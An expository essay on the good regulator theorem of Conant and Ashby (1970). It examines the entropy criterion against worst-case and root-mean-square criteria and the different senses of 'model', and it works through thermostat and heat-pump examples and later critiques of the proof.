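# The entropy criterion in the good regulator theorem: success under a fixed distribution of system states

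## The set-up: a system, a regulator and an outcome

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, presented it as proof that anyone who wants to control a complex system has to model it. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some result steady, such as a thermostat. In Conant and Ashby's example, the regulator is a hunter who has to adjust his aim for the angle of a passing pheasant and the direction of the wind. People usually quote the theorem as the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

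Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as "good" when it made outcomes as predictable as possible, given one fixed set of probabilities for the system's states. Because this standard is a kind of average, a regulator can meet it and still do badly in a state that rarely occurs.

According to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*, Ashby was a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics who built the homeostat, an early self-adapting machine, and taught at the University of Illinois from 1960 to 1970. Conant was an information engineer at the same university. Researchers still ask what a competent agent must have learned about its surroundings, and they cite the theorem because it is the classical answer. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) introduces it that way. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) trace its influence through control theory and cognitive science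 in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

### A thermostat with three states

In a simple example, a room has a unit that can heat or cool it. The weather outside, which is cold, mild or hot each day, is the system state, S. The unit can heat, idle or cool, and what it does is the regulator action, R. The temperature at which the room then settles is the outcome, Z. A fixed rule, the outcome map ψ (psi), gives the outcome for every pair of action and state, so Z = ψ(R, S). Conant and Ashby's wider diagram also includes disturbances, such as snow at an airport, that drive the system and may reach the regulator too, but their proof needs only S, R, Z and ψ.

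The table gives the outcome map for the room in degrees Celsius, along with the probability of each kind of weather.

| System state (S) | p(S) | Outcome if the unit heats | Outcome if it idles | Outcome if it cools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.6 | 20° | 12° | 4° |
| Mild | 0.3 | 28° | 20° | 12° |
| Hot | 0.1 | 36° | 28° | 20° |

The second column is the state distribution, p(S). Conant and Ashby took it as given and constant, and interpreted it as the relative frequency of each state. The regulator does not affect it.

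The designer can choose the policy, written p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy may be deterministic, with every probability either 0 or 1, or it may involve chance. Because the action probabilities depend directly on S, the notation assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state. A real thermostat relies on a sensor, which can be inaccurate.

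The state distribution, the policy and the outcome map together determine the probability of every outcome. The probability of a pair of state and action is the probability of the state multiplied by the probability of the action in that state. The probability of a given temperature is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that lead to it. Suppose the unit always heats on cold days, always cools on hot days, and on mild days idles or heats with equal chance. The room reaches 20° on all cold days (0.6), all hot days (0.1) and half of the mild days (0.15), so the probability of 20° is 0.85. It reaches 28° on the other half of the mild days, with probability 0.15.

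### Entropy as the measure of success

Conant and Ashby considered several ways to score a regulator. One, which they took from Gerd Sommerhoff's work of 1950, is to name a set of good outcomes, G, and require that the outcome fall inside it whatever the disturbance. Another is to require that the outcomes have a small root-mean-square on some numerical scale. They settled on Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

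H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over all outcomes z, and base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. The quantity −log₂ p(z) is large when z is improbable and zero when z is certain, so it can be read as the surprise of seeing z, and entropy as the average surprise.

If the room is always at 20°, the only probability is 1, its logarithm is 0, and H(Z) = 0 bits. If the room is at 20° on half the days and at 28° on the rest, each outcome contributes 0.5 × 1, and H(Z) = 1 bit. If the split is 0.9 to 0.1, the common outcome contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and the rare one 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, for a total of 0.469 bits. The rare outcome accounts for most of this entropy, but the total is less than half that of the even split. The coin-flipping policy above, with its split of 0.85 to 0.15, has an entropy of 0.610 bits.

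Under the 1970 definition, a regulator is successful if H(Z) is as small as the outcome map and the state distribution allow. For this room the minimum is 0 bits, because the regulator can keep the room at 20° by heating when it is cold, idling when it is mild and cooling when it is hot.

Conant and Ashby preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes that have names but no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. But entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. Suppose the unit holds the room at 20° on cold and mild days and fails on hot ones. If it idles in the heat, the room reaches 28°, and if it runs the heater, the room reaches 36°. Both policies split the outcomes 0.9 to 0.1, so both score 0.469 bits, even though the second makes the room 8° hotter on hot days. For the same reason, a constant 12° scores the same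 as a constant 20°. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which develops a rival version of the theorem, lists among the original's limits that the criterion can reward predictable and trivial outcomes.

### Averages and guarantees

An average-case criterion weights a policy's performance in each state by the probability of that state, while a worst-case criterion sets a standard that the policy must meet in every state in a stated set. Computer scientists have debated the same choice for decades when comparing algorithms across inputs. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, starts from the observation that for almost any two algorithms, each beats the other on some inputs. For example, one sorting method is very fast on lists that are already in order but slow in general, while another takes about the same time on every list of a given length.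 To call either one better, we must first decide how to reduce its results across all inputs to a single number.

Policies raise the same difficulty. For example, the room above could have either of two faulty units. One has a sensor that fails in hot weather and reads cold, so it heats on hot days. The other is stuck on idle. The miss is the distance between the room's temperature and 20°.

| Unit | Room on cold, mild and hot days | Average miss | Worst miss | H(Z) |
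|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fails in heat | 20°, 20°, 36° | 1.6° | 16° | 0.469 bits |
| Stuck on idle | 12°, 20°, 28° | 5.6° | 8° | 1.295 bits |

The unit with the bad sensor has a much smaller average miss than the stuck unit, because it fails on only a tenth of the days, but its worst miss is larger. Only the stuck unit would meet a requirement that the room always stay between 12° and 28°. Sommerhoff had this kind of requirement in mind, with a goal set and no probabilities.

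The average miss also depends on the probabilities of cold and hot days. Swapping them, so that 60 percent of days are hot, raises the average miss of the unit with the bad sensor to 9.6° and leaves the stuck unit's at 5.6°. The worst misses and the ranking by entropy do not change. The unit with the bad sensor now has an entropy of 0.971 bits, still below the stuck unit's 1.295, since it produces two different temperatures and the stuck unit produces three. Entropy measures the average surprise of the temperatures, not their average distance from the target, so a regulator that overheats a room on most days can have lower entropy than one that misses by a little in both directions.

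The support of a distribution is the set of states to which it gives more than zero probability. All three states in the table of the room's weather are in the support. If hot days never occurred, the support would contain only cold and mild, and what the unit does in the heat would not affect any average taken under p(S). A worst-case criterion may cover only the support or every state that one can describe, and the two versions can give different results for the same policy.

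Neither a worst-case nor an average-case criterion is right in general. Roughgarden points out that a good worst-case guarantee frees the user from having to know which inputs will turn up, but can also be badly pessimistic. His best-known example is the simplex method, a procedure for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which is fast in practice even though contrived problems make it take exponentially long. *Distributional Analysis* (2020), a later chapter of the same book, recommends averages where plenty of recent and representative data make the distribution well understood. Taking p(S) as given is reasonable for a thermostat with fifty years of local weather records. It is much less reasonable when the system's rare states are also the dangerous ones, because the records contain few examples of them.

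### What "has a model" can mean

The word "model" in the slogan is also imprecise. Writers on the theorem use it for at least three different things, and a regulator can have one without the others.

The weakest sense of "model" is state-dependent action, in which the state determines what the regulator does, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Conant and Ashby's theorem uses this sense when it describes the regulator's actions as "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". A switch wired to an outdoor thermometer qualifies. Strictly, the stuck unit does too, since a function may give the same value for every state. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator which merely copied its input to its output would count as a model in this sense, however complex the system. He argued that people making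 a model ordinarily reconstruct a system's variables or structure from some information about them.

His own proposal uses a stronger sense, the stored belief. The regulator receives evidence about the state instead of seeing it directly, and stores the posterior, meaning the probabilities of the states given that evidence. Suppose the room's sensor has a light that comes on with probability 0.9 on cold days, 0.2 on mild days and never on hot ones. The joint probabilities of the light being on and each kind of weather are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for cold, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for mild and 0 for hot. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives a posterior of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. A unit has a stored belief if something inside it differs whenever those three numbers differ, however it encodes them.

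Beliefs need not involve probabilities. Virgo and colleagues work with sets of possible states, so after the light comes on the belief is "cold or mild". They also hold that an outside observer attributes the belief to the regulator, by finding an interpretation of its internal states under which those states change as a reasoner's beliefs would. On their account, the same device can have several such interpretations. Proving that a regulator "has" a belief in this sense therefore establishes less than proving that it contains a memory someone could inspect.

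The remaining sense is the transition model, which holds the rules by which the system changes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, within a stated error, of the probability that the system moves to state s′ when it is in state s and the agent takes action a. It explicitly distinguishes this from a representation of the current state alone. For the room, a transition model would include facts such as the chance that a mild day follows a cold one. The unit's action does not affect the weather, so here the rule is the same for every a. An almanac holds facts of this kind but not today's temperature, which is all a thermometer shows.

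The thermostat example doesn't need a transition model, because it has no later state to predict. A state occurs, the unit acts, the room settles, and the score depends on how often each temperature results. S could stand for a whole week of weather, and Conant and Ashby did allow their variables to depend on earlier times, but H(Z) would still score outcomes and would not test whether the regulator could predict the next state.

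### What success can force

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that an agent with a perfect model of the world can look up the result of every possible action and take the best one, if we ignore the computation this requires. A model is therefore sufficient for success. According to the slogan, it is also necessary, which is much harder to show. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes this distinction for the classical results in control, which prove that an optimal controller can run on a stored belief but leave open whether it has to.

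The thermostat achieves a perfect score without storing a posterior or making a forecast. It is a three-way switch wired to an outdoor thermometer, and it holds the room at 20°, so the entropy of the outcome is 0 bits. Its designer may have needed the outcome map to wire it correctly, but the switch contains only the wiring.

The question for the 1970 theorem and later ones is what a regulator must contain to succeed, and for which system states, when success is measured under a single distribution over those states.

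## Conant and Ashby's theorem of 1970 and what its model is a model of

In 1970, designers of regulators treated a model as an optional aid. A team planning traffic control for an airport might begin by modelling the flow of aircraft, or might decide that this was a waste of time. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that the team could not succeed without building a model, knowingly or not. They hoped the same proof would show neurophysiologists what a brain must do. Their theorem is much narrower than this, and they changed their standard of success before they began the proof.

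### From the hunter's aim to the entropy of outcomes

Their first standard is Sommerhoff's, which Ashby had restated in the language of sets in 1967. A disturbance D acts on both the system and the regulator. One function, φ, gives the system state for each disturbance, another, ρ, gives the regulator's action, and the outcome map ψ combines the two. For the hunter, D includes the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and the hunter's own posture at that moment. S covers the movements of bird and gun, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and the goal set G contains the events in which the shot hits the bird. The hunter is a good regulator if

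ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) ∈ G for every disturbance d.

This is a worst-case criterion, so a hunter who misses only in a rare crosswind fails it, as does one who never hits anything. Conant and Ashby wrote that it had withstood twenty years of scrutiny and covered the great majority of accepted cases of regulation.

They then mention, in a single sentence, the root-mean-square as a standard for outcomes on a numerical scale. It is the square root of the average squared error. In the room described earlier, the unit with the bad sensor has a root-mean-square error of 5.1° and the one stuck on idle has 6.7°. Squaring makes large errors count for more, but a large error still counts for little if it is rare enough, so this is an average-case criterion.

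The third standard, which the proof uses, is that H(Z) is minimal. With p(S) fixed, this is also an average-case criterion, because each state contributes to the outcome probabilities in proportion to its own probability. Conant and Ashby defended the choice by comparing entropy with the root-mean-square. They argued that the two tend to agree, since both are zero when the outcome is constant, but conceded that a mathematician could devise examples in which they differ. They gave no similar argument that low entropy keeps the outcome inside G.

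A regulator with the lowest outcome entropy need not achieve the goal. Suppose the only outcomes are "hit" and "miss", and that on 5 percent of flights a gust makes a hit impossible. A hunter who hits whenever a hit is possible has an outcome entropy of 0.286 bits. A hunter who always fires into the ground always misses, so his outcome entropy is 0 bits, and he is the successful regulator by the 1970 definition. By Sommerhoff's definition, neither hunter succeeds, because neither can hit the bird in a gust. Conversely, a hunter who always hits the bird, sometimes in the wing and sometimes in the breast, satisfies Sommerhoff's definition every time but has positive entropy if Z records where the shot landed.

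In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, the philosopher Thobani charitably suggests that if G is narrow, keeping the outcome inside it may require making the outcome as predictable as possible. Thobani also reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby saw confining the outcome to a narrow range as the hard part, and the location of that range as a matter of choice. This fits a thermostat with a dial, but not the hunter, who can't turn a reliable miss into a reliable hit.

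### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about the "simplest optimal regulator" of a "reguland", Conant and Ashby's word for the system under regulation. It states that a mapping h: S → R relates the regulator's actions to the system's states. "Optimal" means that H(Z) is minimal, and "simplest" means that the policy is deterministic.

Most of the work is in a lemma: under an optimal policy, all the actions that the regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby proved it by contradiction. Suppose that in state s an optimal policy sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes takes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let a and b be the overall probabilities of z₁ and z₂, summed over all states, and label the outcomes so that a is at least as large as b. Now change the policy in state s alone, so that it takes r₁ a little more often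 and r₂ a little less, and an amount of probability Δ moves from z₂ to z₁. All other outcomes keep their probabilities, so only two terms of the entropy change:

−(a + Δ) log₂(a + Δ) − (b − Δ) log₂(b − Δ)

As Δ grows, this sum changes at the rate log₂[(b − Δ)/(a + Δ)]. The fraction is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. But the policy was supposed to have the lowest possible entropy already, so no optimal policy can mix r₁ and r₂ in this way. (The argument needs s to have more than zero probability, since otherwise there is nothing to move.)

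For example, suppose the unit always heats on cold days and cools on hot ones, but on mild days heats with probability 0.7 and idles with probability 0.3. The room is then at 28° on 21 percent of all days and at 20° on the other 79 percent, and the entropy is 0.741 bits. On mild days 28° is more common, but the comparison in the proof is over all days, where 20° is more common, so idling more often on mild days lowers the entropy. The entropy reaches 0 when the unit idles on every mild day.

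The second step removes any randomness that makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose the unit has two heating elements, and either one brings the room to 20° on a cold day. A policy of choosing between them by coin toss is optimal and satisfies the lemma. Conant and Ashby pick one element arbitrarily and set its probability to 1, which leaves H(Z) unchanged. Repeating this for every state gives a policy with exactly one action per state, which is the map h.

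A designer who wants the lowest entropy therefore needs to search only the deterministic policies, of which there are 27 with three states and three actions, rather than the continuum of random ones. It is less obvious for entropy than for an ordinary score that deterministic policies are enough. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator maximising expected utility can choose the best action for each observation separately, but one minimising entropy cannot, because several narrow distributions may combine into a wide one. For example, a room that is always at 20° on cold days and 28° on mild days is perfectly predictable on either kind of day, but not over the year.

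Sommerhoff's criterion would also yield a map, and much more easily. If some policy keeps the outcome in G, a designer can choose, for each state, one of the actions that the policy uses there. But the lemma would fail, because with a goal set of 19° to 21°, a regulator could let the room vary between those temperatures on mild days and still be good. Minimal entropy rules out this variation.

### When two outcome distributions tie

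For convenience, Conant and Ashby assumed that every optimal policy gives the same distribution of outcomes, p(Z). In principle, two optimal policies could produce different distributions with the same minimal entropy. If the unit had a second, stronger cooling setting that brought the room to 12° on hot days, it could hold the room at either 12° or 20° all year, and both policies would have an entropy of 0 bits. Conant and Ashby remarked that allowing for such ties would only complicate the proof, and Wentworth agreed in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the assumption merely saves legwork.

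Harwood showed how to do without it. Hold the policy fixed everywhere except at one observation, where the regulator divides its probability between two actions. Let P₁ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took the first action there, and P₂ the distribution if it always took the second. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, with some weight λ on P₁. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts:

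H(λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂) ≥ λH(P₁) + (1 − λ)H(P₂)

If P₁ and P₂ differ and λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the left side is strictly larger. Four cases then cover everything:

- If P₁ has the lower entropy, the regulator does best by always taking the first action.
- If P₂ has the lower entropy, it does best by always taking the second.
- If their entropies are equal but the distributions differ, either action will do, and any mixture is worse than both.
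- If the distributions are identical, the mixture makes no difference and the randomness is needless.

The tie between 12° and 20° is a larger example of the third case. A unit that tossed a coin each morning to choose between the two policies would have an entropy of 1 bit, although each policy alone has an entropy of zero.

Neither the argument nor the original lemma depends on whether another optimal policy exists. The lemma starts from a single optimal policy and improves it, so the assumption of uniqueness is harmless.

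### "Every" good regulator

Virgo and colleagues write that the paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms", because it does not show that every good regulator is a model, as its title claims. They credit the mathematician John Baez (2016) and Wentworth with noticing this in earlier blog posts. The unit that tosses a coin to choose between two heating elements is a counterexample, since it is optimal but its action is not a function of the weather. Thobani's more exact statement is that if an optimal regulator exists, then at least one optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the state.

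Conant and Ashby had already said nearly the same thing. Their first comment after the proof is that other regulators may be just as successful as the simplest ones, but that any optimal regulator that is not a model is unnecessarily complex. The complaint therefore applies to their paper's title, not to the theorem.

Thobani also doubts that "simplest" is the right word. In the proof it means that H(R|S), the uncertainty about the action once the state is known, is zero. An engineer might find a noiseless device harder to build than a slightly noisy one. The word is also misleading because this condition excludes chance but no other kind of complication, so a map that assigns a different action to each of a thousand states is as "simple" as one that assigns the same action to all of them.

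### What the map h leaves out

For the room, the map h has three entries, one action for each kind of weather, and the theorem doesn't require the regulator to hold anything more.

In particular, h need not represent the outcome map ψ. If a second room were 5° warmer than the first under every combination of weather and action, the same three entries would hold it at 25°, so no one could tell from the switch's wiring which room it came from. Nor could anyone infer p(S) from the wiring, since the same entries keep the first room at 20° however often each kind of weather occurs. (When no policy can hold the outcome constant, the best h may depend on p(S), but it is still only a list of actions.) The switch need not represent the system's dynamics either, since it works equally well whether cold days come in long spells or at random.

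Even the state may leave little trace in the action. The mutual information between S and R, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other, is

I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R|S)

The theorem makes the last term zero, which leaves I(S; R) = H(R). For the three-way switch that is 1.295 bits, and an observer can identify the weather from the action. But H(R) can also be zero. In Thobani's example, a golfer putts on ground sloped so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is therefore an optimal regulator. Its angle is a constant function of the hole's position, so it carries no information about where the hole is.

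The regulator in Wentworth's objection is at the other extreme. It copies its input, so its action carries all the information there is about the state. The constant map and the identity map both satisfy the theorem's definition of a model, so satisfying it is not evidence of a model in any usual sense. Harwood describes the result as behavioural and not structural. It restricts how a regulator's outputs depend on its inputs, and any internal mechanism that produces this dependence satisfies it.

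Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, cite the 1970 theorem as an inspiration but set it aside because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". They instead define a world model by what can be recovered from a network's internal activity. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner receives a camera image and sends commands to its motors. Its network has a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can recover the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity. They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover the position from the image itself, and as "emergent" only if none could recover it from the output. It is "causal" if the output, or some aspect of it, depends on the model.

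The three-way switch fails the first of these conditions because its input is already the weather, and the second because its three actions correspond one to one to the three kinds of weather. Li and colleagues also deny that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts every board perfectly from a stored table of move sequences. For a finite set of states, h is a table of the same kind. Their definition is not especially demanding, since it requires only a representation of the current state, and they leave the effects of actions for later work.

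Thobani requires a model to make predictions that represent variables in the system and that the agent can use to guide its actions. A table of actions makes no predictions. Anyone is free to define "model" differently, but then the designer at the airport learns only that the best controller does the same thing whenever the situation is the same, which is no reason to build a simulation first.

### Isomorphism

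Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. They began with a clear example, a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral at about one hundredth of its size, and moved by small steps to a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map that preserves only the connections. They found no natural point at which to stop. They then turned to the mathematical idea of isomorphism, but found as many definitions of it as of "model". They admitted that it might seem "one could make practically any assertion one likes (such as that in our title)" by adjusting the definitions.

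One definition on their list would have supported the slogan much better. It comes from a 1966 book on sequential machines by Hartmanis and Stearns, and it compares how two machines change over time. Let δ(s, i) be the system's next state after state s and input i, and let δ′ be the corresponding rule for the model. With h₁ translating states and h₂ translating inputs, the definition requires

h₁(δ(s, i)) = δ′(h₁(s), h₂(i))

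In words, letting the system take a step and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then letting the model take a step. A regulator with this property would track the system's changes, at least coarsely. According to Virgo and colleagues, the intuition behind such definitions is that a controller must behave like the system to predict it.

The theorem delivers a weaker relation. If σ gives the system's state for each common input i and ρ gives the regulator's action, there is an h such that

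ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every i.

Conant and Ashby called this a type of isomorphism. In ordinary mathematics, an isomorphism allows each side to be recovered from the other, but this relation does not require that. A constant ρ, for example, stands in this relation to every system. The abstract's claim that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated" will lead most readers to expect far more than the equation provides.

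*The Algorithmic Regulator* repeats the common criticism that Conant and Ashby's paper defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof does not clearly establish the headline claim. The criticism of the proof is right, but the criticism of the definitions is a little unfair, because "H(Z) is minimal" and ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) are both exact, and the paper states them before drawing its conclusions. The looseness is in the words Conant and Ashby attached to these conditions.

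### What the regulator can see

The proof describes a regulator by p(R|S), as if the system's state were its input. Wentworth objected that the paper first sets up a different problem, in which the regulator receives the disturbance D, and that Conant and Ashby switched problems without mentioning it.

Conant and Ashby drew two diagrams. In their figure 1 the disturbance reaches the system and the regulator separately, and in figure 2 it reaches the regulator only through the system. They considered it a strength of the proof that it covers both, and held that the modelling is stronger in figure 1. In figure 2 the regulator receives the state and translates it into an action, whereas in figure 1 it receives only the disturbance and must still produce an action that matches the state.

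Suppose that barometric pressure and the date together determine the weather, and that the unit reads a barometer and a calendar instead of an outdoor thermometer. Many combinations of readings go with a cold day, and the simplest optimal unit has to heat on all of them. This takes more than passing on a signal, but it doesn't follow that anything inside the unit stands for "cold", because the unit could use a long table that maps each pair of readings directly to an action. On Wentworth's analysis, the regulator is only equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it. If the best action were the same in all weather, the unit could ignore both instruments.

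The argument for figure 1 also depends on D determining S completely. Conant and Ashby's function φ guarantees this, and Wentworth thinks this is probably what they meant. But many regulators have no such input. In Harwood's example, the state is a string of ten bits and the regulator receives only the first five. It cannot respond differently to two strings with the same first five bits, so it cannot use most of the policies p(R|S). Harwood extended the theorem to this case, again using minimal entropy as the standard, and found that the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the posterior over states. Wentworth had earlier shown the same for expected utility, before changing the problem so that the regulator has to store the posterior.

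Conant and Ashby explicitly set aside a large class of regulators, those that respond to an error after it has occurred. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat if the blood cools. Because the blood has to cool first, some variation always remains and H(Z) cannot reach zero. Nerves in the skin register cold air sooner and let the body act before the blood temperature falls. The rest of the paper considers only this second, anticipatory kind, though Conant and Ashby add that much of it also applies to the first. An ordinary room thermostat belongs to the first kind, because it measures the room's temperature and not the weather. A commenter on Harwood's post objected that the theorem therefore leaves out most of what engineers call control, and asked for a practical example to which it does apply. Harwood answered that it is a toy model.

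### The claim about brains

Conant and Ashby drew their boldest conclusion from this small result. According to the abstract, a brain that is a successful and efficient regulator for survival must learn by forming one or more models of its environment. In the closing discussion they go further and announce a "theoretical neurology", in which it is no longer an open question whether the brain models its environment.

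The theorem does not show that a brain must learn by forming a model of its environment. It compares finished policies and does not consider how a regulator arrives at one. It also assumes that the brain minimises the entropy of some outcome, under fixed probabilities, with full information about the state. Under those assumptions, a brain that uses no unnecessary randomness responds in the same way whenever its environment is in the same state, but so does a simple reflex. The theorem therefore gives experimenters no reason to expect a map or a forecast in neural tissue.

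Later writers have nonetheless relied on the stronger reading. Thobani lists several in psychology, neuroscience and robotics, among them Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada (2013), who cited the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models, by which they meant representations it can use to simulate possible futures. The paper is also part of its field's canon, and Crutchfield wrote a modern commentary on it, *Requisite Complexity*, for the collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Conant and Ashby for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates. It adds that the model must capture every feature needed for control, which may include spatial, temporal and social structure, and argues that a good decision must take account of future effects. Good decisions may well require this,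 but the claim needs a separate argument, because in the 1970 proof the regulator acts once, the outcome follows, and there are no later effects to consider.

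## A regulator that cannot hold the outcome constant

The three-way switch keeps its room at 20° in all weather, so the probabilities of cold, mild and hot days do not affect its design. Many regulators cannot hold the outcome constant under any policy. For these regulators, the policy with the lowest outcome entropy can depend on the state distribution p(S), even if the outcome map ψ stays the same.

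### A heat pump with four states

Suppose a second room has a heat pump that is either on or off. It warms the room on cool days and cools it on warm ones. In extreme weather the building's central plant overrides the pump, so the pump's setting makes no difference.

| System state | Outcome with the pump on | Outcome with the pump off |
|---|---|---|
| A: cool | x (20°) | y (18°) |
| B: warm | x (20°) | w (22°) |
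| C: very cold | y (18°) | y (18°) |
| D: very hot | w (22°) | w (22°) |

Let all four states have probability 0.25. If the pump is on in both A and B, the room is at 20° on half of all days and at 18° and 22° on a quarter each, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the pump is off in both, the room is at 18° on half the days and at 22° on the other half, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the pump is on in only one of the two states, the entropy is again 1.5 bits. The regulator that never runs the pump is therefore the successful one under the 1970 definition.

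That pump misses 20° by 2° every day, while a pump that runs in A and B misses by 2° on only half of the days. Their root-mean-square errors are 2° and 1.41°, so the second pump is better by this measure, but the first is better by entropy. Conant and Ashby's reason for expecting the two measures to agree applies only when the outcome is constant, which is impossible in this room.

Now let A and B have probability 0.49 each, and C and D 0.01 each. With the pump on in A and B, the room is at 20° on 98 percent of days, and the entropy is about 0.16 bits. With the pump off, the days are still split evenly between 18° and 22°, and the entropy is still 1 bit, so the best policy is now to run the pump.

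To find where the best policy changes, let C and D each have probability ε, and A and B each have probability 0.5 − ε. Leaving the pump off gives an entropy of 1 bit for every ε. Running it in A and B gives h(2ε) + 2ε bits, where h(t) is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities t and 1 − t. The two policies tie when ε is about 0.114.

| Probability of C, and of D | On in A and B | On in only one of them | Off in both |
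|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.161 bits | 1.071 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.10 | 0.922 bits | 1.361 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.20 | 1.371 bits | 1.485 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |

Even a designer who knew ψ perfectly and whose pump could read the state every morning would need p(S) to choose between these policies. The pump's setting does not matter in C and D, so a pump wired permanently on is optimal when extreme weather is rare, and one wired permanently off is optimal when it is common. Neither pump needs to read the state. The optimal setting depends on how often each kind of weather occurs and carries no information about today's weather.

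### When the distribution makes no difference

At the end of their comments on the theorem, Conant and Ashby relax the assumption that p(S) is constant. If the system's statistics change slowly, they write, the theorem holds over any period in which p(S) is roughly constant, and the mapping h changes from one period to the next. Harwood, explaining the theorem in 2024, said instead that a different distribution changes the entropy the regulator reaches but not which regulator is optimal. The heat pump shows that this is not true in general, but it is true of Harwood's example, because there the regulator can produce the same outcome from every state.

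Ashby's 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, contains a game of this kind. One player, the disturbance, picks a number, the regulator answers with a Greek letter, and a table gives the outcome. In the passage that *Cybernetics Requisite Variety Selection 13* (2020) reproduces, Ashby observes that the regulator can force any of the outcomes a, b and c, whatever the number is.

If some outcome z* can be reached from every state, the policy that always produces z* has an outcome entropy of 0 bits, the minimum, under every distribution p(S). It also satisfies Sommerhoff's worst-case criterion for any goal set that contains z*. Conversely, a policy with zero entropy must produce the same outcome in every state that has nonzero probability. The average-case and worst-case criteria therefore coincide at zero entropy, as long as the designer wants the constant outcome. p(S) can also be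 irrelevant when the states share no reachable outcome. For example, a regulator whose actions have no effect is optimal under every distribution.

Where no common outcome exists, the choice of regulator can depend on the length of the period. Suppose that days in the cool half of the year are cool with probability 0.98 and very cold with probability 0.02, and that days in the warm half are warm or very hot with the same probabilities. Leaving the pump off holds the room at 18° throughout the cool half and 22° throughout the warm half, so the entropy within each half is 0 bits. Running the pump gives 0.141 bits in each half. Over the whole year, however, cool and warm days each have probability 0.49, very cold and very hot days each have probability 0.01, and the entropy criterion favours running the pump. Conant and Ashby's advice to take periods of roughly constant p(S) would favour treating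 the two halves separately, which means leaving the pump off and never having the room at 20°.

The two calculations disagree because pooling distributions adds entropy. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (Krishna, Latha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in games where one player tries to concentrate a distribution and the other tries to disperse it. If the score were linear in the probabilities, averaging over random events before scoring would give the same result as scoring each event and then averaging. With entropy, the two procedures give different games. When a player's random choices are averaged before scoring, the game may not have a settled value, because the result can depend on which player commits to a strategy first.

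### Entropy and counted variety

Ashby's older measure of spread, variety, does not use probabilities. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Variety*, his 1956 book defines the variety of a set as the number of its distinct elements, or the base-2 logarithm of that number. Leaving the pump off allows two outcomes, a variety of 1 bit, and running it allows three, or 1.585 bits. A designer who minimised variety would leave the pump off however rare extreme weather was.

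Counting the possible outcomes gives each one the same weight, so an outcome that occurs on one very hot day in a century matters as much as a common one. In that respect, a count is closer to a worst-case criterion than entropy is. But like entropy, it doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good, and here it also selects a pump that never brings the room to 20°.

The number of possible outcomes and the entropy are both averages based on 1/p(z), where z is a day's outcome. For an outcome that occurs on one day in a hundred, 1/p(z) is 100. The ordinary average of 1/p(z) over all days is the number of possible outcomes, because each outcome contributes p(z) × 1/p(z) = 1. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p(z)), so the rare 22° day adds 0.01 × log₂ 100, or about 0.066 bits, to the entropy, but 1 to the count. *Set Covering Problems with General Objective Functions* (2008) makes the same connection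 for a family of problems in computer science, with counting as the harmonic mean of group sizes and entropy as their geometric mean.

The heat pump is a small instance of one of those problems, *minimum entropy set cover*. Each element of a collection may belong to several sets, and the task is to assign each element to one set that contains it so that the entropy of the assignments is as low as possible. Here the elements are days, and each set contains the days that allow a particular temperature. Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret (2010), in *Minimum Entropy Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, point out that an assignment can use arbitrarily many sets and still have arbitrarily low entropy. For example, if a room is at 20° with probability 0.999 and the remaining 0.001 is spread evenly over a thousand other temperatures, the entropy is 0.021 bits, compared with 1 bit for a room that alternates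 evenly between two temperatures.

### Entropy as an expected loss

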